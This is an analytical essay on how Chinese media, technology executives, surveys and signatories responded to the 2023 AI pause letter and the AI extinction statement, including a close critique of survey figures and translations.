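The Chuangtoutiao text preserves the letter's practical proposal much better than the reasons for it. It correctly gives the length and scope of the pause and the demands for verification and for governments to step in.

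Chuangtoutiao's early translation renders the letter's "safety protocols" as 安全协议, a term that would explain the odd phrase "security agreement" in China Daily's opinion item. This makes it a little more likely that China Daily's writer was working from a Chinese text.

### Headlines about Musk

Chinese headline writers treated the letter as Elon Musk's. Chuangtoutiao's headline said Musk was calling for the pause, and the site gave the original title as "Musk's open letter (full text)". The CSDN blogger put Musk's name and the date in brackets after the title, as if Musk were the author.

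Redian News' headline, *别让GPT-4再进化!马斯克带头签署千人联名信* ("Don't let GPT-4 evolve any further! Musk leads thousand-person joint letter"), continues with an "urgent" call for labs to halt research immediately. The other WeChat article's headline says GPT-4 is too dangerous and all AI labs must stop research at once. Both headlines present a pause in training the most powerful systems as a halt to research, which the signatories had expressly not asked for.

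Time's headline also led with Musk, so putting him first was not specific to Chinese coverage. He was famous in China, where Tesla has a large factory, while Bengio and Russell were little known outside computer science.

None of the Chinese headlines mentions that Musk had also helped to found OpenAI and later left it, although this gave editors an obvious story about a jilted founder trying to slow down a rival. The closest is that of an article dated 3 April on the website of uSmart Securities, a Hong Kong broker, *馬斯克等千人聯名呼籲暫停研發更強大的AI* ("Musk and a thousand others jointly call for a pause in developing more powerful AI"). The article is a Chinese version of Reuters' report on the experts who objected to the letter's use of their work. It opens with a "Beijing time" dateline, as mainland news sites do, so it may well have come from one of them.

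The uSmart headline contrasts Musk's call with an AI expert's remark that some of the claims were "deranged" (精神錯亂). The article reports that the Musk Foundation is the institute's main funder, and that critics accuse the institute of putting imagined doomsday scenarios ahead of current problems such as racist or sexist bias in software. It also says that civil society groups in the United States and the EU had been pressing lawmakers to restrain OpenAI. If the article did first run on the mainland, readers there could read Western criticism of the letter within five days.

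### A vocabulary lesson from Tsinghua

On 7 April, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy used the letter to teach English. Its *专家呼吁暂停人工智能开发* ("Experts call for a pause in AI development") is number 87 in a series that explains topical words to Chinese readers, with short translated extracts from the foreign press.

The editors took their extracts from eleven Western outlets, including The Guardian, the BBC, Bloomberg, the *Wall Street Journal* and CNN. Few people in China could easily have read all of these in the original. The six entries are "capability overhang", "mitigate danger/risk", "pump the brakes", "moratorium", "upend professions" and "hiatus". "Capability overhang", the least familiar, means that an AI system has abilities its developers have not yet discovered. It describes one of the signatories' worries more precisely than anything in the early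 newspaper articles.

The glossary omits all four awkward phrases, but this is weak evidence of censorship because there was no particular reason to include them in a list of idioms. The "moratorium" entry does include the demand that governments step in if labs refuse to pause. The editors give 暂停 ("pause") as a translation of "pump the brakes", "moratorium" and "hiatus", which hides the difference between a company choosing to slow down and a government ordering it to stop.

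In their own short introduction, the editors say that it would be very hard to persuade the wider technology industry to pause and that governments were unlikely to act quickly. They do not say whether a pause would be a good idea. The only outright criticism comes from Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm ABI, who told CBS that the letter raised legitimate concerns but that parts of it, including the request to pause development beyond GPT-4, were "ridiculous".

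### The companies say no

Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, responded to the pause letter at the Boao Forum on 30 March. She said the company did not want to see "GPT-4 related technology" stop or slow down, according to China Daily, and argued that nobody can stop or reverse a technology once it has advanced. She also called the technology a double-edged sword and wanted more work on AI that is "safe, controllable and benefits human beings".

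Du addresses whether a pause is possible, not whether it is desirable. Her argument is rather sweeping, given that the signatories had pointed to human cloning and heritable gene editing as technologies that societies had managed to hold back. Her phrase "GPT-4 related technology" also covers much more than the systems they wanted to pause, so the confusion in China Daily's summary of the letter may have begun with her rather than the reporter.

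Other speakers at Boao were less direct. Shen Dou, an executive vice-president of Baidu, said that Chinese companies should act as soon as possible "instead of thinking too much", and predicted that more than half of all people would eventually work as "instructors" guiding AI. Baidu had presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, two weeks earlier. Shen then discussed how companies should use AI to build on their strengths, so he may have been giving business advice rather than answering the letter. The economist Justin Yifu Lin of Peking University accepted that technological progress might mean fewer jobs, but thought it would also give people more opportunities to enjoy life.

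Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360, an antivirus company, gave the fullest reply in a Weibo post that day. Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) covers it in the most detail. Zhou argued that GPT would start an industrial revolution bigger than the internet and raise productivity, making countries more competitive, so China had to catch up. As someone in the security business, he believed that the greatest risk to security was a lack of development. He said Chinese companies needed about two years to reach the level of GPT-4, so it was too early to worry about the risks. He also thought the evolution of AI no longer depended on what any individual wanted.

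Zhou's two-year estimate undermines his own case, because it implies that he should have welcomed the pause on purely competitive grounds. If Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4, a six-month pause on anything more powerful would not have slowed them, and it would have held OpenAI back while they caught up.

Perhaps he read the letter as a call for a general halt, as the WeChat headlines did, or feared that a short pause abroad would lead to lasting restrictions at home. He also had a product to promote, since 360 had already shown some of its work on its own model. His security argument probably sounded better in Chinese, because 安全 means both "safety" and "security", which let him answer a worry about unsafe AI by claiming that China would be insecure without it.

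Even if Zhou's argument holds for Chinese models, it does not address the risks of American ones. GPT-4 was already in use, and any risks from its successors would arise whether or not Chinese companies had caught up. Zhou agreed with part of the signatories' diagnosis, saying that something "beyond human imagination" had happened in the evolution of GPT, but he expected people working with computers to become "Homo sapiens 2.0".

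Global Times also quoted Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who opposed the letter because he thought technological progress should not stop. The reporter then noted that science ministry officials had promised strong support for AI in February. The article appeared in the English edition, for foreign readers, which also printed the letter's line about "propaganda and untruth". Chinese readers could find Zhou's argument on Weibo, but it is unknown how many of them saw the other executives' remarks.

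No large Chinese developer is known to have backed the pause, although the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported that some entrepreneurs had signed. Within two weeks of the letter, Alibaba and the AI company SenseTime had both unveiled large models. The signatories had asked whether people should build minds that might replace them, and SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, promoted something close to that. He predicted that AI programs would soon do 80 per cent of the work of developing AI, with human programmers giving directions and tidying up, Fortune reported.

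Chinese technology executives differed on how quickly to move on generative AI. In *China's Big Tech bosses take different business approaches towards generative AI*, Deng and Jiang described Pony Ma of Tencent and Charles Zhang of the internet portal Sohu as more measured, while the heads of Baidu and Alibaba were releasing new products quickly. Caution about adopting AI too hastily is a business judgement and does not mean that Ma or Zhang agreed with the letter.

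Zhou revised his timetable less than eleven weeks after his Weibo post. *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0* (Lv, 2023) reported that on 13 June he said Chinese models were on a par with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and were chasing GPT-4 "at a rate beyond imagination". Zhou was launching his own chatbot at the time, so he had an incentive to talk up Chinese progress. If he meant it, though, the two years that had made worrying premature were running out quickly.

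By March 2024 he was voicing concern about AI. According to a post on 360's own forum, he told China Daily that AI's security problems posed significant dangers and that he, as a member of China's top political advisory body, would propose regulating them. He gave the example of deepfakes that criminals could use for fraud, a risk much closer to an antivirus company's business than the loss of control the signatories had feared.

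## Surveys of Chinese opinion on a pause

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one of the pause letter's Chinese signatories, surveyed opinion on the letter while Chinese executives were rejecting it. He runs two centres in Beijing: CAIEG, which studies the ethics and governance of AI, and CLAI, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence. By 4 April 2023, within a week of the letter becoming news, 566 people from most of China's provinces had filled in the centres' anonymous online questionnaire.

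CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reported the survey results on 25 April. About a third of respondents favoured some kind of pause, slightly fewer opposed one, and most of the rest expected it to have no effect. Nine in ten respondents wanted compulsory rules for large AI models.

### What the 566 respondents answered

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
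| Pause training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% | 167 |

The headcounts are calculated from the percentages. The four shares add up to 93.12 per cent, and the paper does not explain what the other 39 people answered.

Supporters outnumber opponents by 187 to 173 if the count includes the 32 people in the second row, but trail by 155 to 173 if it doesn't. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about four points, so neither lead means much.

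The answers also mix two questions, whether a pause is desirable and whether it would work. Someone who wanted a pause but expected OpenAI to ignore it could have picked either the first answer or the last. Some of the 167 sceptics may have sympathized with the letter, though others plainly didn't; one comment called the whole idea "just a show".

In their written comments, supporters raised most of the letter's worries, including opaque models, misuse, unemployment and loss of control. They also raised a few that went further, such as the enslavement of humanity. Opponents wrote that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, that development and governance could proceed together, or that nobody could really stop. Some thought large models were overrated and did not want the state to favour them with investment.

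The paper's list of objections to a pause does not include Zhou Hongyi's main argument, that China had to catch up. The only comment the paper reports on rivalry between countries supports a pause, on the grounds that large models are a dangerous tool of national competition. The paper lists only selected objections, so some opponents may have made Zhou's argument too.

Respondents disagreed far less about regulation. The centres asked whether a framework for ethics, safety and governance should be mandatory for every large model used in "social services", which probably means services to the public rather than welfare. Of all respondents, 90.81 per cent said yes, as did 82.66 per cent of those who opposed a pause. The question was easy to agree with because it mentioned no cost or particular rule. The authors call the result a consensus and say opponents of a pause see such a framework as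 "the key to solving the problem". The answers can't show that, because a person can want safety rules without believing they are sufficient.

### Who answered

The authors do not say how they found their respondents, who evidently chose to fill in an online form about large AI models. Of these, 92.05 per cent already knew about such models, and 85.16 per cent had used products based on them at least occasionally. The usage figure is remarkably high for a country where ChatGPT was officially unavailable and Baidu had presented Ernie Bot less than three weeks earlier. People who build AI were also heavily represented. The percentages for those working on large models are consistent with a group of 70, which would be one respondent in eight.

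Zeng had signed the letter, and he is the first of the write-up's four authors, all from his two centres. If the questionnaire spread through his contacts, it probably reached an unusual number of people who shared his concerns. The many AI developers among the respondents may have shifted the results the other way, since they were more likely than others to oppose a pause. It is unclear how far the two effects cancelled out. Zeng's centres still published the figures, even though most respondents did not support his position.

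The centres did not report how many respondents had read the letter, or in what form. Any who knew it only from a WeChat headline about halting all AI research may have been judging that idea rather than the narrower pause the letter proposed.

### Errors in the write-up

The paper first gives 45.71 per cent as the share of those against a pause who worked on large models, and later as the share of people working on large models who were against a pause. The later version is almost certainly right, because 45.71 per cent matches 32 people out of 70, and the 81.43 per cent of the same group who wanted mandatory frameworks matches 57 out of 70. No whole number of the 173 opponents comes to 45.71 per cent.

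The slip makes it look as if nearly half the opponents had a professional stake in large models. If there were in fact 70 such people, they made up only about 18 per cent of the opponents.

The comment about national competition is attributed to 0.15 per cent of participants, which is impossible because one person is 0.18 per cent of the 566 participants. The figure may be a percentage of comments rather than people, or of all forms received, including those later discarded.

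Neither error affects the main results, which all correspond to whole numbers of people, but the errors are a reason to be wary of the breakdowns by profession, where the groups may be tiny. For example, all the respondents from psychology and cognitive science supported mandatory frameworks, but that group may have had only 17 people, since another of its percentages fits 4 out of 17.

### Students at Peking and Tsinghua universities

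Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students at China's two most prestigious universities about AI on 18–20 April 2024. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published the results that August in *Survey*. Of the students, 43.29 per cent opposed "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems" worldwide for at least six months, 35.16 per cent supported it, and about 21 per cent were neutral or uncertain.

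Corvino and Li recruited students through Treehole, a forum at each university that only current students can enter, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan (about 0.40 to 2.80 dollars). They warn against applying the results to China as a whole. They had to collect WeChat IDs to make the payments, which could have made students careful about what they said.

In a version of *Survey* posted on the online forum LessWrong, one of the two researchers says that they worked without official approval, that nobody gave them trouble and that students seemed relaxed about taking part. Some of the answers support the last point. More students named surveillance or loss of privacy as their top AI concern than any other risk, even though this was not obviously safe to tell a stranger who had their WeChat ID.

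The opening summary of the Jamestown article also misprints two figures, evidently by dropping the digits before the decimal point. It gives support for government regulation as 31 per cent, but the main text has 85.3 per cent. It gives the share of students who think AI will not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States as 7 per cent, but the correct figure is 60.7 per cent.

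Support for a pause was similar in the two surveys, at 33.04 per cent in the first, counting both kinds of pause, and 35.16 per cent in the second. Opposition rose from 30.57 to 43.29 per cent, but the answer options in the second survey could account for the whole increase. The students had no option for saying that a pause wouldn't work, so those who thought so had to choose between opposing it and staying neutral.

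The students were also asked about a pause on "large-scale AI systems" with no threshold specified. Such a pause could have stopped work at their own universities and future employers, whereas a pause only on systems beyond GPT-4 would have affected almost no Chinese laboratories in 2023.

### The American polls

Corvino and Li compare their result with American polls in which a pause was much more popular.

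| Respondents | When | Kind of pause | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 566 people in China | To 4 April 2023 | Beyond GPT-4, or all large models | 33.04% | 30.57% |
| 1,028 students in Beijing | 18–20 April 2024 | Large-scale AI systems | 35.16% | 43.29% |
| 20,810 US adults | 3 April 2023 | Some kinds of AI development | 69% | 13% |
| 1,000 US adult citizens | 7–11 April 2023 | Some kinds of AI development | 57–61% | 19–22% |
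| 2,444 US adults | April 2023 | Certain kinds of AI development | 51% | 25% |

The polling company YouGov (2023) ran the largest of these surveys. It told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the follow-up, YouGov tested three wordings on different groups of about 330 people each. Support for a pause was 57 per cent with a bare question, 61 per cent with the original wording, and 60 per cent with a version that added critics' arguments. With groups this small, those differences could be chance.

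Support had been 69 per cent with the original wording a week earlier. It may have fallen to 61 per cent because people in the second poll first considered nine ways in which humanity might end, because the sample was smaller, or because a few days had passed. If answers to an identical question from one company can differ by eight points within a week, a similar gap between surveys in two languages would mean very little.

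Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, used a more neutral introduction that mentioned only "some" technology leaders and included the view of others who disagreed. Support was 51 per cent after weighting to match the US population. Corvino and Li cite this figure correctly, but for YouGov they give 58–61 per cent in favour and 19–23 per cent against, which differs slightly from YouGov's own numbers. They probably took these ranges from Rethink Priorities, which gives the same ones, and they leave out the 69 per cent.

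The gap between the countries is still large, with even the lowest American figure 16 points above the students' support. Part of the gap may come from the phrase "some kinds of AI development", which lets people imagine a pause on whichever kinds they dislike. The samples also differ. The American pollsters adjusted theirs to represent the whole country, while the students were young, highly educated and about 60 per cent male. Rethink Priorities found that men supported a pause less than women did, and that the oldest Americans supported it most. But supporters outnumbered opponents in every American group it examined, so age and sex alone are unlikely to explain the students' answers.

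Optimism about AI is a more plausible explanation. Among the students, 80 per cent thought AI would do more good than harm, against 48 per cent of Americans in the Rethink Priorities poll. That poll also found that people who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. But even this comparison is shaky, because a Monmouth University poll in January 2023 had found only 9 per cent of Americans expecting more good than harm. The Monmouth poll offered fewer answer options and described AI as computers that can "think for themselves".

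According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, the 2026 AI Index found that more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents, but less than 45 per cent of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. The article cautions that, among people who remember China's mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same to outsiders. In the United States, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67 per cent supported pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place.

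A pause was therefore probably less popular among educated, AI-using Chinese people than among Americans generally, but the size of the difference is unknown. Nobody knows what the wider Chinese public thought. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, judged existing surveys of the Chinese public outdated, small and often imprecisely worded, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023). Its next review, *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), still found none with a fully representative sample.

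### Respondents compared with the press

Zeng's respondents were divided over a pause, as was the press, where opinion writers in state newspapers supported one and company executives opposed it. The resemblance is fairly superficial, because the opinion writers were addressing foreigners in English and only one of their pieces appeared before the questionnaire closed. That piece, China Daily's call for a "suspension button", came out one day before the close. Respondents were much more likely to have seen the translations on technology sites or the executives' replies.

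The executives' position was more common among people who work on large models, but far from unanimous. More than 27 per cent of that group, and of other AI researchers, supported some kind of pause. Chinese readers would have seen little sign of this support at the Boao Forum, where no executive is known to have backed a pause. An anonymous questionnaire lets engineers disagree with their executives, who speak for their companies.

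The third of Zeng's three camps, those who thought a pause would not work, appeared less often in the opinion pages. Du Lan of iFlytek came close to this view when she argued that nobody could stop a technology, as did the Tsinghua editors who doubted that the industry would agree. The press and Zeng's respondents agreed most on regulation. Gong called for laws in a column, and Wenhui Daily presented the CAC's draft rules as a sensible response. Zeng's respondents had overwhelmingly backed mandatory frameworks a week before the draft came out.

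No Chinese press report of the survey's results has turned up, but the searches were too few to rule one out and did not cover Weibo polls. The known write-up is in English, and its title seems meant for foreigners. Shen's interview with Zeng in Wenhui Daily, published 17 days after the survey, was an obvious opportunity to mention the results. Shen opened by asking Zeng why he thought a pause was necessary, but neither mentioned Zeng's survey of 566 people.

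The Paper, a party-owned news site in Shanghai, ran a poll in March 2024. Zhou, Ng and Tse report that 63 per cent of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and it is unclear what they took "loss of control" to mean.

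## How the extinction statement was reported

Chinese reports on the extinction statement are harder to find than reports on the pause letter, and many of the known ones are short, translated or in English. Global Times gave the statement the most serious treatment, including an essay by Zeng Yi, who had signed both documents. Chinese editors seem to have had little objection to the word "extinction", which even appeared in a Global Times headline for domestic readers.

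### The first two days

The Center for AI Safety released the statement on 30 May 2023, the day the Central National Security Commission met in Beijing. One of the earliest reports, ChainCatcher's *OpenAI CEO and 350 other AI industry professionals sign an open letter* (2023), is timestamped 22:31 that day. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site that publishes in Chinese and English, credited the New York Times and put "extinction risk" in its headline.

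At least one Chinese blogger also seems to have worked from Roose's article in the New York Times, since the post has the same description of more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. The blogger mistranslated the key phrase in the statement's only sentence as 人工智能灭绝的风险, which most naturally means the risk of artificial intelligence going extinct. A later paragraph makes clear that humans are the ones in danger.

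Because the extinction statement is only one sentence long, the blogger added a full Chinese translation of the pause letter. The translation probably came from an article written in March, because it gives the number of signatures as 1,125. It keeps the letter's warning about democracy, which two other mainland translations had dropped, so it looks even less likely that officials ordered the phrase removed. The blogger also pasted in the English list of the extinction statement's signatories. The list includes Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, a title that a mainland state newspaper would be very unlikely to print without quotation marks.

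TechNode, an English-language site about Chinese technology, ran a four-sentence brief on 31 May and gave half of it to signatories from Chinese institutions. It named Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and mentioned a 2020 article Zeng co-wrote on cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics. TechNode counted more than 370 signatories and credited the Center for AI Safety. The brief included names that the press release had left out, so its writer had probably read the list on the centre's page.

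The Center for AI Safety was keen to advertise this support, and its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* the following week listed China first among the signatories' countries. But TechNode's readers are mostly foreigners, so its brief did little to make people in China aware that three Chinese scientists had signed.

Two Hong Kong outlets put "extinction" in English-language headlines. RTHK's *AI poses 'extinction' risk, say experts* (2023), from the city's public broadcaster, was online by 10:59 on 31 May. It opens with almost the same sentence as the South China Morning Post's *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war, pandemics, say experts*, which credits the news agency Agence France-Presse, so RTHK evidently used the agency's story too. Hong Kong's media work under different rules from the mainland's, so both reports are weak evidence of what mainland editors could print.

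Searches in Chinese for the statement found no report by Xinhua, CCTV or The Paper, and no original article by the larger technology sites. As with the pause letter, the lack of results is weak evidence that nothing was published.

### Fortune China and the objection about present harms

On 3 June Fortune China, the Chinese edition of the American business magazine, published a translation of an article by Bove (2023) that Fortune had run in the United States on 30 May. The article names Altman, Hinton and Bengio as signatories and mentions Musk in connection with the pause letter. Neither version names anyone from a Chinese institution. The Chinese editors therefore removed no one, but they also didn't add the three signatories who were from Chinese institutions, although their readers would presumably have been interested.

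Bove reports two versions of the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and the Chinese text includes both. Some experts thought it was counter-productive to discuss a future danger while misinformation and bias were already doing damage. Others accused chief executives like Altman of discussing the future danger to draw attention away from current problems, such as fake news in an election year.

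Where Bove wrote "existential risks" in these passages, the translator used the starker term 灭绝风险, "extinction risk". The terms are not quite equivalent, since researchers also use "existential risk" for disasters that would leave survivors but permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

Chinese writers had no settled term for the broader idea. In Shen's interview for Wenhui Daily, Zeng said that generative models were developing fast enough to turn potential risks into 实存风险 within weeks. He may have meant existential risks, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean risks that have become real. A translator for a business magazine had good reason to choose a word that everybody knew. Fortune China's version is stronger than the English, whereas a nervous editor would have softened it.

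The page also prints Bove's English text below the translation. In it, Hinton explains that he did not sign the pause letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". Fortune China readers who knew English could therefore see the American counterpart of Zhou Hongyi's argument that China had to catch up.

### Zeng Yi's essay

Global Times published Zeng's essay in its English edition on 4 June. His centre for AI ethics and governance posted the text under his own title, *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023).

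Zeng begins by assuring readers that the people behind the two documents do not want to hold AI back. He writes that controlling the risks serves the "steady and healthy development" of AI, a phrase he uses four times and that would suit a Chinese government document. His reassurance fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter, whose signatories did want to hold back one part of AI for six months.

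He adds that everyone has a right to know about the risks, and that developers have a duty to ensure AI does not threaten humanity's existence, or at least to make such a threat as unlikely as possible. He accepts that perhaps only a minority have signed so far, but expects the majority to join eventually.

The statement's organisers had put AI next to pandemics and nuclear war without explaining the comparison. Zeng justifies it by saying that all three dangers are hard to predict accurately, have wide effects, concern the interests of all humankind and can kill on a large scale. A global financial crisis would meet the first three conditions, so the comparison depends on the fourth. Zeng therefore has to explain how AI might kill people, which is already clear for viruses and nuclear weapons.

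He briefly discusses the long-term danger that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and superintelligence might far exceed human intelligence and see people as ants. He writes that "many believe" superintelligence would compete with humans for resources and might even threaten their survival. He presents this as other people's view and thinks humanity might be able to cope if researchers start working on the problem now.

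Zeng sees a much more pressing near-term danger in AI that is not intelligent enough. In his view, current systems process information and only seem to understand it, so they make mistakes that people cannot foresee. Such a system would not know what humans, life or death are. If it began an operation that threatened human survival, it could not recognise what it was doing, and people might not notice in time.

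In Wenhui Daily's feature in May, Zeng and two other experts had said that current models were not really intelligent, which made the pause letter's question about machines outsmarting people seem remote. In Global Times, Zeng used the same premise to argue that the danger could arrive before superintelligence does. This also answers the critics in Bove's article fairly well, because if the faults of existing systems could themselves threaten human survival, discussing that threat does not distract from the faults.

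But Zeng doesn't explain how a system that understands nothing would gain the power to kill. A chatbot that doesn't know what death is can't kill anyone unless somebody connects it to something lethal. His examples of autonomous weapons, deliberate misuse of AI, and systems that exploit and worsen hostility and prejudice between humans help a little. He adds that AI-generated disinformation has already damaged social trust and that computer networks can magnify such risks worldwide.

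Autonomous weapons could kill large numbers of people, but Zeng does not describe the several further steps that would lead from there to human extinction. The link between disinformation and extinction is even less direct. Zeng says the risk from misuse is nearly impossible to predict and control, which is a reason for caution but not evidence of how likely extinction is.

He says developers should build and release safety solutions. Users, governments, the public and the media should learn about the risks, and researchers should put AI through "extreme and stress testing". He also suggests a Global AI Safety Committee, with every country taking part, so that countries share the benefits of AI and work together to keep it safe.

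Zeng does not say whether this committee could inspect a laboratory or stop a training run, and seems more concerned with its membership than its powers. In May, OpenAI's leaders had proposed a tougher body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites.

### Three headlines

Global Times titled the essay "Global AI regulations needed urgently to ensure future human safety". Zeng's own title was about catastrophic risks rather than regulation. The word "regulation" does not appear in the essay as his centre posted it, and the closest thing to it is the proposed committee. "Future human safety" also fits poorly with his view that the nearer risks are the urgent ones.

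Newspaper editors everywhere rewrite academics' titles, so the change may not mean much. Still, "urgently" is stronger than anything in Zeng's title, which ends with the reassuring "healthy development". In the English text, Zeng writes of existential risks and threats to human survival, but he doesn't use the word "extinction" or quote the statement's sentence.

The newspaper's Chinese edition was much blunter than the version for foreigners, which is the opposite of what one might expect. The headline on its article about the statement was the question of whether AI will wipe out humanity (AI会灭绝人类), and it used 灭绝, the ordinary word for extinction. This headline is the best evidence so far that a central party newspaper could present the idea to the domestic public.

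It is less certain whether Zeng's essay itself appeared in Chinese. Two searches for a version in 环球时报, the Chinese edition, found none, but the article about wiping out humanity has three contributors, Zeng, Chen and Li, and the first is presumably Zeng Yi. The English essay may be a longer or reworked version of what he wrote there. Without a comparison of the two texts, it is unclear whether Chinese readers saw the whole argument, especially the proposal for a global committee.

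### A conference in Beijing

In June several foreign signatories spoke at events in Beijing, in person or by video, which gave Chinese journalists a local reason to cover AI risk. On 8 June Zhang Ya-Qin hosted a discussion at Tsinghua with Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of the University of Cambridge, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023). All three had signed the extinction statement. Over the next two days, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, held its annual conference, where Altman gave a keynote.

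Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023), an English-language article dated 29 June, draws on that conference. Gong Qian edited it, presumably the same Gong who had supported the spirit of the pause letter in April. The article opens with the claim that AI systems need to be "safe, controllable, and aligned with human intentions and values". It then quotes Altman's prediction that artificial general intelligence will surpass human expertise in almost every field within ten years. Altman also wanted common international rules and hoped Chinese researchers would make large contributions.

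Huang Tiejun, the academy's director, acknowledged that AI's unpredictability makes it hard to regulate but not, in his view, unmanageable. He said that people are unpredictable intelligent systems too, and the article adds that ethics and laws are well-established norms for them. The comparison is weakest for the most powerful systems, because laws restrain people partly because they fear punishment and because nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else combined.

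Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences was more pessimistic about cooperation. In a comment to Global Times that Gong reused, he said it would be hard while some Americans were "hyping" a threat from China. Gong ends with Tegmark, who says that East and West now have the same incentive to keep building AI, but not so fast that "we lose control".

Gong's article does not mention the extinction statement, which Altman and Tegmark had signed, or use the word "extinction". The statement was a month old by then, so it may have stopped being news. Still, in April Gong had devoted a column to a foreign letter and quoted only Westerners. In June the same newspaper covered much the same worry by reporting on a conference in Beijing, quoted two Chinese experts and mentioned no petition.

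### The two documents compared

| Outlet | Date in 2023 | Language | Signatories from Chinese institutions | Term for the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNode | 31 May | English | Names three | "global human extinction" |
| Fortune China | 3 June | Chinese, with English | Names none | 灭绝风险 ("extinction risk") |
| Global Times, English edition | 4 June | English | One, as the author | "existential risks" |
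| Global Times, Chinese edition | After 30 May | Chinese | Probably one, as a contributor | 灭绝人类 ("wipe out humanity") |
| Science and Technology Daily | 29 June | English | Names none | "lose control" |

In the coverage found so far, the pause letter received more attention than the extinction statement. China Daily alone published at least three items about the letter within about five days. No similar coverage of the statement has been found, though the searches concentrated on Chinese-language outlets. No Chinese technology executive is known to have responded publicly to the statement, whereas several had rejected the letter by the evening of 30 March.

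Chinese writers tended to treat the statement as a follow-up to the pause letter. The blogger, Zeng and the editors of the Chinese Global Times all mentioned the letter, as did Bove in the article that Fortune China translated. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replaced Musk, who had not signed the statement, as the famous name in the coverage. ChainCatcher mentioned him in its headline, and Fortune China illustrated its translation with his photograph.

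The word "extinction" was far more common in the later coverage because the statement is about extinction, while the pause letter does not contain the word. Any writer who quoted the statement had to translate the word. Chinese readers had already encountered the idea in March, when Secrss, a Chinese information-security site, summarised the pause letter and asked whether technology companies were advancing AI too fast and might threaten human survival (威胁人类的生存).

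People's Daily is not known to have covered the extinction statement in 2023, but its commentator Peng Fei later interviewed Zeng about a similar document, an open letter calling for a temporary "prohibition" on developing superintelligence. China Daily published excerpts from the interview in English in February 2026 as *Superintelligence development*. Its editors described the letter in their introduction and added that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

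## How the Chinese signatories were presented at home

At least a dozen people working in mainland China or Hong Kong appear to have signed the pause letter or the extinction statement. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both, and seems to be the only one who explained his signature at length in a mainland newspaper. Shanghai's Wenhui Daily presented him as an authority on the ethics of AI. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu executive who headed an institute at Tsinghua University, signed the extinction statement and got far less attention for it. Neither man's career seems to have suffered.

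### Who signed what

| Person | Position in 2023 | Document | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Researcher, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Both | Organisers' list, own interview |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Institute dean, Tsinghua University | Extinction statement | Organisers' list, his institute |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Assistant professor, Tsinghua University | Extinction statement | Organisers' list |
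| Zhang Jianyi | Professor, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | Extinction statement | Organisers' list |
| Brian Tse | Head of Concordia AI | Extinction statement | Organisers' list |
| Cai Hengjin | Professor, Wuhan University | Pause letter | Early list, own interview |
| Zhang Yizhe | Associate professor, Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Pause letter | Early list, own interview |
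| Zhao Yaxiong | Chief executive, Tricorder Observability | Pause letter | Early list, own interview |
| Chen Yongli | Founder, Edgenesis | Pause letter | Early list, own interview |
| Alfonso Ngan | Associate dean of engineering, University of Hong Kong | Pause letter | Early list, own interview |
| Jia Xiaoxuan | Associate professor, Tsinghua University | Pause letter | Early list only |
| Huang Tiejun | Director, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Pause letter | Second-hand report only |

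The names on the extinction statement are more reliable than those on the pause letter, because the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature. A 31 May copy of its list includes Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhan and Tse, as well as two philosophers at Hong Kong universities.

Zhang Jianyi probably signed after 31 May, because the Center for AI Safety's current list places him between two people whose names were adjacent on that date. He works at a college run by the General Office of the party's Central Committee, so at least one person in a very official job thought it safe to sign.

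The organisers displayed the Chinese names prominently. On 31 May Zhang Ya-Qin was seventh on the list, just above Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Zhan, an assistant professor, was thirteenth, nine places above Stuart Russell.

The early lists for the pause letter contained false names, so a name on one of them is weak evidence that the person signed. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blogger's copy with about 1,340 names, probably dates from 30 March. Zeng is not on it, so he presumably signed later, which would explain why the earliest Chinese reports did not mention him. It would not explain why Gong's column in Science and Technology Daily, which appeared two weeks later, also left him out.

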